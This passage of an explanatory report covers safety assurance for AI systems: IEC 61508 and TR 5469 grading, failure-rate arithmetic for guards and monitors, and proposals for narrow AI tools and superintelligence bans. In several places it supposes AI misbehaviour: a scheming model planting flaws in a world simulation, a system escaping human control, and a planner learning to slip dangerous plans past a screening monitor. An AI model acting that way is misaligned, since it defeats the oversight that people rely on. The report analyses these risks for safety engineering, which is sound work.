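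$$\frac{\text{tolerable rate of accidents}}{\text{rate of dangerous situations}} .$$

Suppose a machine gets into a dangerous state once every 10 years. If that state could kill someone, the engineers might tolerate one accident in 20,000 years, so the safety function may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed. If the worst outcome is a broken finger, they might tolerate one accident in 500 years, which allows one failure in 50.

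IEC 61508 sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A rarely needed function meets SIL 1 if it fails less than one time in 10. Each further level is ten times stricter, up to one in 10,000 for SIL 4. The broken finger requires SIL 1 and the fatal accident SIL 3. By the $3/n$ rule, 30 realistic tests without a failure would support the SIL 1 figure, and each further level would take ten times as many.

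The standard also prescribes how to develop and check the software, and those methods rely on people writing a specification and then a program to match it. Developers of a trained network mostly have data instead. But TR 5469 says the level of safety a system needs does not depend on whether it uses AI. A neural network that stops the saw has to meet the same target as a switch, though engineers would need a different way to show that it does.

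### Levels of use and classes of technology

The scale for influence has six usage levels. Most of the examples in the table are illustrations, since TR 5469 gives only a few.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make the system's decisions automatically | A network that decides when to stop a robot |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | A network that looks for faults in the stopping circuit |
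| B1 | Used only to develop the system, and the resulting function can decide automatically | A language model that writes the stopping program |
| B2 | Used only to develop the system, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically | A language model that helps write a fault display |
| C | Not part of the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that changes how often a robot needs its emergency stop |
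| D | Not part of the safety function, and kept from affecting it | A program in a sandbox, sealed off from the safety software |

The other scale has three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
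- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and no known methods make up the difference.

One product can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that do a network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained model that runs on them is more likely to be Class II or III.

Combining the scales gives a grid. Existing standards are enough for Class I technology at every level. Class II technology needs an appropriate set of extra requirements at levels A1 to C. For Class III at those levels, nobody knew of a suitable set when TR 5469 came out. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class, because the AI cannot affect the safety function. Level D is also the only level where the grid allows a system to keep learning while in use.

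### A Go engine, an aircraft network and a hand-written controller

KataGo belongs at level D, since no safety function depends on its moves. Its network is probably Class III, because nobody can specify a good move in every position or say which failures retraining has removed, but the class doesn't matter at level D. If someone connected KataGo to a robot arm that placed the stones, it could stay at level D as long as a separate circuit limited the arm's force and KataGo couldn't change the limit.

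The collision-avoidance networks belong at A1 if the aircraft turns without anyone's approval, and perhaps at A2 if a remote pilot decides. They fit Class II best. Existing standards were not written for trained networks, but engineers can compare the networks' output with a table of correct advice and prove that the networks follow specific rules.

A hand-written controller that shuts off a boiler at a set pressure would be A1 and Class I. Strictly, it isn't AI, but TR 5469 assigns the same class to simple models whose parameters engineers set by hand. The Therac-25's software would also have been Class I, even though AECL used the available methods badly, because the class depends on which methods engineers could use.

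The usage level is close to what this report calls connected authority, at least for safety functions. The class matches mechanistic understanding less closely, since a network nobody can explain can still be Class II. Neither scale measures severity. A1 covers both the saw's switch and the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, and only the required failure rate under IEC 61508 distinguishes them.

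Engineers can therefore improve a system's grading in two ways, the first of which is to explain the network. TR 5469 accepts that if people could fully explain a network's behaviour, they could treat it as Class I, and could also extract what it has learned and rewrite that as ordinary software. But it warns that an explanation of a network's middle layers cannot justify a safety claim, because unexplained processes in other layers may invalidate the explanation. The proofs about small transformers were limited in the same way by whatever they left unexplained.

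The other way is to lower the usage level and leave the network as it is. TR 5469 suggests this for systems trained by AI-versus-AI competition, which include KataGo, because engineers struggle to find a reliable source of correct answers to test them against. If a redesign means the risks no longer depend on the network, the network's usage effectively moves to level C.

### The planned successor

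TR 5469 calls its grid an example, and engineers still have to work out what an "appropriate set of requirements" is for their own system. ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, to go further. According to the proposal published by the British standards body BSI, the specification is needed because existing general standards don't cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt.

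TS 22440 began as a single document but now has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The committee registered ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* as a new project in May 2024. Companies are meant to use the requirements alongside existing safety standards, according to the German project entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, were still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026.

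### Assurance as justified confidence

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines assurance as the process of justifying a claim that a system will never do certain harmful things, or will do them only very rarely. Engineers present this justification in an assurance case, which breaks the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. A system can be reliable even if no one can justify that claim. Much recent work has made AI more reliable, but Bloomfield and Rushby don't consider it assurance because it gives no justified upper limit on failures.

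Understanding a system's design allows stronger predictions from the same operating record. Bloomfield and Rushby report that, without such knowledge, $n$ hours without failure give only even odds of another $n$. If engineers have studied the design closely enough to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same record makes another $10n$ hours without failure likely.

This makes an airliner's target of a billion hours more realistic. Only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so their makers might need confidence in just 100,000 hours, which 10,000 hours of testing would support. A first year without failures then supports confidence in the next, when the fleet flies more hours. The method exposes early passengers to a greater risk than later ones, although Bloomfield and Rushby consider it tolerable. It also assumes that the future will be like the past.

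Engineers have no comparable grounds for the 95% when a network is opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand AI well enough to provide them. They therefore recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and relying instead on something simpler that can overrule it.

### The arithmetic of a guard

A guard is a simple component that can block an opaque component's actions before they take effect. TR 5469 describes two versions. A monitor can switch to a simple back-up, such as turning off the power, when it detects danger. A supervisor, sometimes called a safety cage, can keep the output within safe limits.

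Egawa and Mariani (2022) present a third design in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* for cases where engineers know of neither a back-up nor safe limits. In this design, several AI models vote. This protection is weaker because opaque models can share a flaw, as the Go engines did with ring-shaped groups of stones.

If the component produces unsafe outputs at a rate $\lambda$, the rate at which they get past the guard is

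$$\text{hazard rate} = \lambda \times P(\text{guard fails} \mid \text{component has failed}) .$$

Suppose an opaque controller gives an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours, and its guard misses one unsafe command in 10,000. If the guard's failures have nothing to do with the controller's, the hazard rate is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{10 \text{ million}}$$

per hour. Showing this by testing the whole system would take 30 million hours without a hazard. Testing the parts separately would take 3,000 hours for the controller and 30,000 unsafe commands for the guard, and both limits would hold together with at least 90% confidence. But the test commands have to resemble the ones the controller really gets wrong.

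Now suppose the guard and the controller read the same sensor, and a fault in that sensor causes 2% of the unsafe commands. The guard misses all of those, because the faulty reading makes the command look safe. Its chance of failing when the controller has failed becomes

$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0201 .$$

The hazard rate rises 200-fold, to about one in 50,000 hours. Giving the guard its own sensor could remove most of the problem, while making it ten times better at everything else would hardly help. A guard that read the same faulty sensor as MCAS would have approved every command to push the nose down.

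Some guards for self-driving cars check each planned manoeuvre against the car's own model of its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if the software that builds the model has missed a pedestrian, the guard has no record of the pedestrian either. They also warn against multiplying two failure rates of one in 10,000 to get one in 100 million, which assumes the failures are independent. No feasible test can confirm that much independence, for much the same reason that no feasible test can confirm a very low failure rate. Engineers can justify modest confidence in independence and look for signs that it is missing.

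### When a guard can work

A guard works only if engineers can specify which states are unsafe, the guard can measure whether the system is approaching one, and there is time to avoid it.

One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples meets all these conditions. An AI flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. The boundary is a set of coordinates, an ordinary navigation system measures the aircraft's position, and an ordinary guidance system can take over. Engineers can assure the whole arrangement without knowing how the AI flies.

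Time determines where the guard has to act. If the aircraft is a drone flying at 20 metres a second that can slow by 4 metres a second every second, it needs

$$\frac{20^2}{2 \times 4} = 50 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. If the guard takes half a second to respond, the drone covers another 10 metres, so the guard must step in at least 60 metres before the boundary, and earlier if there is a tailwind. A very cautious guard has its own cost. TR 5469 notes that if the limits are too tight, the AI ends up doing whatever the limiter would have done, and there is no point in having it.

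Self-driving cars often fail the condition about measurement. A guard can easily calculate whether a car will hit an object, but it needs the objects' positions, and finding those usually takes machine learning. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path.

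A simpler guard, such as radar connected to an emergency brake, avoids machine learning but may brake hard for harmless objects such as a cardboard box, and stopping suddenly in traffic is also dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting a second AI system between the driving system and the emergency brake. This second system might classify the box as an unidentified obstacle and change lanes early. Nobody could assure it to a high standard, but it would only have to make emergency braking rare.

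Engineers can also narrow the task to make a simple guard possible. If a driverless shuttle bus has its own track instead of sharing the road, it no longer needs sophisticated AI to perceive its surroundings. The narrower range of situations improves safety without anyone understanding the AI better.

A person can act as the guard, but it is hard to show that a person will do so reliably. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because it seems to be going too slowly, unaware of black ice on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby add that people tend either to ignore automation or to trust it completely.

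### Tasks that no simple guard can check

The main objection to guards is that for many tasks, no simple component can recognise a bad output. Some AI outputs are easy to check. If a program can verify a schedule or a piece of code, it doesn't matter how the AI produced it. But Bloomfield and Rushby know of no reliable way to check a strategy for a game or a real-world situation before using it, except perhaps with another AI system.

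A simple rule stopped KataGo from passing too early, but a guard against bad ring moves would need to be better at Go than KataGo in the positions where it fails.

General-purpose models make this even harder. Engineers can work out the dangers of a medical adviser or a flight controller from its job and surroundings, but a general model may be used for any job in any setting. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a model asked to rewrite a text, where a guard cannot determine from the request whether the user is a non-native speaker who wants better English or a student committing plagiarism.

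Chatbot developers often use the word "guardrails" for much looser protections, including training the model to follow a list of principles. University of York's *New white paper* (2024) raises the question of whether this idea is too simple and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk, especially in general-purpose AI. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that training a model to follow principles seems rather effective, but nobody can predict when it will fail. For assurance, they would want an external guard to enforce the principles, but they doubt that one could work for every use of a general model, because it would need accurate information about each situation.

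I think the objection holds for bad outputs, but dangerous ones can be much easier to recognise. The Therac-20's circuits blocked unsafe beams, though they could not have distinguished a good treatment plan from a poor one. Such safeguards don't help when the error itself is the danger, as when a network overlooks a tumour in a mammogram. The only way to catch that mistake is for someone, or something at least as good at finding tumours, to look at the image again.

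## Proposals to rely on narrow AI tools

Some researchers and campaigners want developers to keep building narrow AI tools, such as programs that predict protein shapes, and hold off on general systems that act by themselves. Some of them expect this approach to deliver most of AI's benefits, and some also want narrow tools to help people manage more powerful systems. Nearly all these proposals limit scope in some way, but they differ in what they require anyone to understand about the systems.

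### Capable, narrow and controllable

In the 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy, generality and capability. The chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples of systems with only one of these properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is capable. Aguirre considers such systems the least worrying, thinks systems with two of the properties need a lot of care, and wants nobody to build one that is strong in all three.

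Aguirre describes AlphaGo as "narrow and very controllable". Its networks are opaque, as KataGo's is, so this control comes from its narrow scope, because the program can only choose moves. Aguirre concedes that narrow systems may have exploitable weaknesses, as KataGo did, and that narrowness itself may cause them. The essay's example is self-driving cars. Fairly small networks drive fairly well, but Aguirre thinks that driving safely enough takes extensive knowledge of the world, even though it looks like a single task. If so, narrow scope can raise the failure rate. For example, a system that has learned only about roads may not predict that a badly tied mattress will slide off the car in front.

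For tools that act autonomously, Aguirre wants a guarantee made up of a probability and "a reason to believe that number". A Go engine easily meets this standard for the risk of harm outside the game, but not for the risk of misjudging a position. An opaque tool with a more dangerous job would need evidence of safety other than its narrow scope.

Aguirre also suggests building large systems from many components, some of them opaque, that work together in ways people can monitor and understand. Aguirre therefore claims both narrow scope and mechanistic understanding for the whole system, but only narrow scope for the opaque components.

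### Opaque parts with known limits

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes a more detailed case for managing without explanations. Instead of one general agent, Drexler imagines a large collection of AI services. Each does a bounded task, such as translation, and some develop new services. Drexler expects the networks inside them to stay opaque and proposes controlling them from outside:

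- **Information.** A network can't use information that it never received and can't infer. No network could work out a Wikipedia article from physics data that contains no language.
- **Resources.** Abilities that don't help with the task take up memory and computing time, so training that penalises those costs tends to remove them.
- **Memory.** Developers can stop a service from carrying knowledge over from one task to the next.
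- **Monitoring.** People can watch which services a system uses. A system that organises food production has good reason to use a delivery service, but a request for help making nerve poisons should set off an alarm.

Drexler calls the result "functional transparency", meaning that we know roughly what a system can and can't do without knowing its algorithm. Creel uses the same term for knowledge of the algorithm itself.

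Knowing a system's training data and output format may be enough to rule out some disasters. To escape human control deliberately, a system would need some representation of the people who might stop it, a plan for getting around them, and outputs that could carry out the plan. AlphaFold learned from protein data, not from descriptions of people or of itself, and it outputs atom positions and confidence scores. Anyone who knows this can see that it has almost no way to take control, even if they don't understand the network at all.

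This argument doesn't cover ordinary accidents. MCAS had no model of the pilots either, and it still brought down two aircraft. The argument also fails for a general model given a narrow task, such as a customer-service assistant, because the model has learned a great deal about people. Drexler's point about resources is weaker now that developers often find it cheaper to adapt a general model than to train a specialized one. The adapted model comes with abilities the task doesn't need, and removing them costs extra.

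In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz defines a "bounded" system as one that is powerful enough to be very useful in one domain but too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. Its developers must understand the domain, rather than the network, well enough to infer that the system won't do unacceptable damage inside or outside that domain. The larger its possible effects, the surer they must be that they can interrupt it. Mateusz gives AlphaFold as an existing example. These requirements rule out automating AI safety research as a whole, because the possible harm is large and people don't understand the field well enough.

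Mateusz lists abilities that several imagined systems should and shouldn't have. An assistant that searches for new drugs should understand the scientific literature but be poor at modelling human psychology. That seems feasible, since chemistry and persuasion have little in common. A programming assistant should write good software but be unable to plant security flaws on purpose. This is much harder because both tasks use the same knowledge, as Moonshot's attempt to filter out hacking skills showed.

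Mateusz requires an AI surgeon to have a planning algorithm that people can understand, in addition to a narrow scope. This proposal too relies on both properties when a mistake could kill someone within seconds.

### Proof in place of explanation

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 that people should build powerful AI only in forms they can prove safe. Dalrymple and colleagues developed a related programme in 2024, called guaranteed safe AI. Its abstract, which Mateusz quotes, describes three components:

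- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

In principle, this approach requires neither narrow scope nor an explanation of the network. Engineers proved properties of the collision-avoidance networks without explaining them, and a proof about a general system would be as valid if anyone could produce one. According to Keep The Future Human, the method already works for short programs and simple properties, such as a person's ability to shut the program down. Aguirre hopes that AI-written proofs will extend the method to the software wrapped around AI systems, and eventually to the AI itself. The wrappers are a much more realistic target because they can be ordinary code.

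The obvious objection is that the world model may be wrong. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most $\varepsilon$ if the model is right, and $w$ is the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + w .$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and $w$ is 1%, the limit is about 1%, and a stricter proof would hardly lower it. Boeing used a small world model of this kind when it wrongly assumed that pilots would react within a few seconds.

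Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model should include uncertainty, even uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. This helps with gaps the modellers know about, but helps less with possibilities they never considered.

Dalrymple's own more ambitious plan would use very advanced language models to help write a detailed simulation of the world. Mateusz points out that a faulty or scheming model might slip vulnerabilities into the simulation. It would be written in a language that people can read and programs can check, but a formal check can't establish that the simulation matches reality.

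Narrow scope reduces this problem. Engineers can model the motion of two aircraft far better than they can model a society, so $w$ is lowest for the systems whose effects were already easiest to limit.

### What draft laws count as narrow

Recent proposals to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, have to distinguish it from the AI they would allow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is another version of the MIRI draft.

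In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI in the US, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar summarise the bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In the same month, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drawn up by the campaign group ControlAI, which published its draft as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

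| Draft | Test | Effect on narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Research that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities" | Allowed and encouraged |
| If Anyone Builds It | No general test | Possible exemptions for activities such as self-driving and medical technology |
| Sanders and Casar | Human-level ability "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or the ability to disempower humanity | Mostly outside the ban |
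| ControlAI | Ability to defeat the authorities, with limits on skills that point towards it | No exemption |

None of these tests depends on whether anyone understands the system. Scher and colleagues justify the halt partly by the opacity of current AI, but they would allow an equally opaque model for diagnosing disease. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent superintelligence. Other laws would have to cover ordinary accidents.

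Scher and colleagues would also limit the computation used in training, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities beforehand. They would ban runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above $10^{22}$, with possible exemptions. This is a poor measure of narrowness. KataGo's training took the equivalent of over 15,000 days on a V100 processor, which can do at most about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ suitable operations a second. At full speed, that comes to

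$$15{,}000 \times 86{,}400 \times 1.25 \times 10^{14} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{23} .$$

Even at a tenth of full speed, the total would exceed $10^{22}$. Without an exemption, the developers of a program that only plays Go would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

ControlAI's draft comes closer to measuring severity. It restricts four skills: breaking into computers, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. The restrictions apply only if the AI can use the skill without meaningful human direction. A program that only designed dangerous viruses could therefore be restricted, even though it would be as narrow as AlphaFold.

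The British bill probably won't pass. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills introduced this way very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government won't support the bill but is considering narrower measures against national security risks.

### Narrow tools that add up to a general one

Suppose a laboratory has three narrow tools. One searches the scientific literature, one designs molecules, and one controls a robot that makes them. No single tool can turn a request into a new substance, but the three can do so together without any changes to them. A set of 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and more than a million possible combinations of any size, including single tools. Testing each tool separately covers only 20 of those combinations.

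Drexler's plan is to get general abilities by combining services, so the safety of those combinations is central to it. Drexler accepts that some combinations could behave in unexpected and harmful ways, and that good services would make it easier to build the general agents that the plan avoids. But Drexler argues that developers can test stable components and learn which arrangements cause trouble, which should be easier than controlling an agent that rewrites itself.

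That reply is fairly convincing when a single developer designs the arrangement, but less so when customers connect tools from several companies, because perhaps nobody has tested the combination. Mateusz rightly argues for assessing the abilities of the joint system as well as those of the model inside it.

The draft laws only partly address combinations of tools. ControlAI's draft would require the British government to report each year on the "aggregation or coalescence of capabilities", but a report wouldn't limit which tools people connect. Sanders and Casar's draft would include systems that someone could easily modify to reach broad human-level ability, which might cover some collections of tools.

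Aguirre would keep people closely involved in important decisions. If a chemist has to approve each design before the robot makes it, the molecule-design tool can't direct the robot on its own. Requiring approval slows the laboratory, however, which gives its owners a reason to drop the requirement.

### Why developers may not stop at tools

Gwern Branwen and Eliezer Yudkowsky are among the best-known critics of relying on AI tools. As Mateusz summarises the objections, an agent that acts is often more useful than a tool that only shows its results to a person, so companies have an incentive to break a tools-only rule or stretch the definition of a tool. A sufficiently capable system might also make itself more like an agent, because acting helps it achieve the goals people give it.

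Drexler replies that customers want particular services, such as a spacecraft design or a proved theorem, and that specialised systems can provide them without a general agent. Mateusz would allow agents but confine each to a narrow domain. KataGo, which plays Go, is a harmless example of an agent that chooses every move without human input.

So far, the leading companies have done what Branwen's side expected. Mateusz wrote in 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were not interested in systems that are safe because they are bounded, and considered general AI the best way to get the benefits. The Claude models that broke into real systems during security tests were general agents with a narrow assignment. Aguirre doesn't rely on companies to choose differently, and argues that legal limits on computation would make systems built from smaller, specialised parts the practical choice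 as well as the safer one.

Another objection is that narrow tools may be too weak to protect people from more powerful AI. Scher and colleagues argue that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, are much cheaper to carry out than to defend against. Defenders could eventually win in some areas, such as software security, but attackers may get capable AI before the defences are ready. These examples concern misuse, but a powerful system that malfunctioned could exploit the same weaknesses.

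Mateusz describes a playful proposal that shows the difficulty. Developers would train a scientific AI entirely on texts translated into Sumerian, an ancient language that almost nobody reads. A less capable program would translate its answers into English, but only if they concerned medical research. The scientific AI would struggle to manipulate anyone directly, but the translator would have to recognise dangerous answers disguised as medicine by a system that knows more about medicine.

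Drexler proposes having several independent AI services check one another's work. But independence is hard to achieve. Go engines, for example, shared a weakness in handling rings of stones.

This objection applies less to Aguirre's plan, which would ban superintelligence rather than rely on tools to contain it. The tools would help institutions manage systems about as powerful as the best ones of early 2025. Narrow tools are much more plausible as a replacement for very powerful systems than as a way to restrain them.

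### A screening tool that people depend on

Narrow scope also does little to limit the harm when a protective tool fails. Suppose an automated chemistry laboratory plans 100,000 experiments a year, ten of which would cause an explosion (the figures are invented). A neural network reads each plan and outputs either "run" or "hold", and nobody can explain how it decides. A chemist reviews every plan marked "hold" and, we assume for simplicity, always recognises a dangerous one.

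Let $N$ be the number of experiments and $d$ the share that are dangerous. The tool misses a share $m$ of the dangerous ones and wrongly holds a share $f$ of the safe ones. If an explosion costs $C$ and a needless review costs $A$, the yearly cost is

$$N\left[\,d\,m\,C + (1-d)\,f\,A\,\right] .$$

Suppose an explosion costs \$10 million and a review costs \$200. The table compares three cut-offs for the tool with the laboratory's old method, in which chemists reviewed every plan and missed 5% of the dangerous ones.

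| Method | Dangerous plans missed | Safe plans reviewed | Explosions a year | Cost of explosions | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists review everything | 5% | 100% | 0.5 | \$5 million | \$20 million |
| Tool, lenient cut-off | 10% | 1% | 1 | \$10 million | \$0.2 million |
| Tool, strict cut-off | 1% | 5% | 0.1 | \$1 million | \$1 million |
| Tool, very strict cut-off | 0.1% | 20% | 0.01 | \$0.1 million | \$4 million |

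The lenient tool would save the laboratory almost \$15 million a year but double the number of explosions. A manager who looked only at total cost would approve it. The strict tool is cheapest overall, and the very strict one is safest.

The tool outputs a single bit, which is about as narrow as an output can be, but one wrong bit can cost \$10 million because the severity depends on the experiment that the tool lets through. Narrow scope ensures that the tool can't design an explosive or order chemicals, but it doesn't reduce the damage from an explosion the tool misses.

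The failure rate therefore has to be low, and it is hard to measure. To show that the tool misses at most 1% of dangerous plans, the laboratory would have to test it on 300 of them without a miss, by the $3/n$ rule. At ten such plans a year, collecting them would take 30 years. Chemists could write test plans much faster, but these would mostly cover dangers they already knew about.

Suppose that 5% of dangerous plans involve a kind of reaction that was absent from both the training data and the tests, and that the strict tool misses all of them. Its true miss rate is

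$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.01 \approx 0.06 .$$

That means about 0.6 explosions a year, slightly more than under the old method, even though the tool seemed five times safer in testing. Someone who understood how the network recognises danger might have predicted the gap. Without that knowledge, the laboratory could still have a chemist review any reaction unlike those in the tests.

Relying on the tool can make things worse. If cheaper screening leads the laboratory to run ten times as many experiments, even a true miss rate of 1% means one explosion a year, twice as many as before. If another AI system plans the experiments and learns which plans get approved, it may start to propose more experiments with the kinds of danger that the tool misses, even if nobody intends this. The laboratory could reduce the damage from any explosion the tool fails to predict, whatever its cause, by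 first trying each new reaction with a thousandth of the material.
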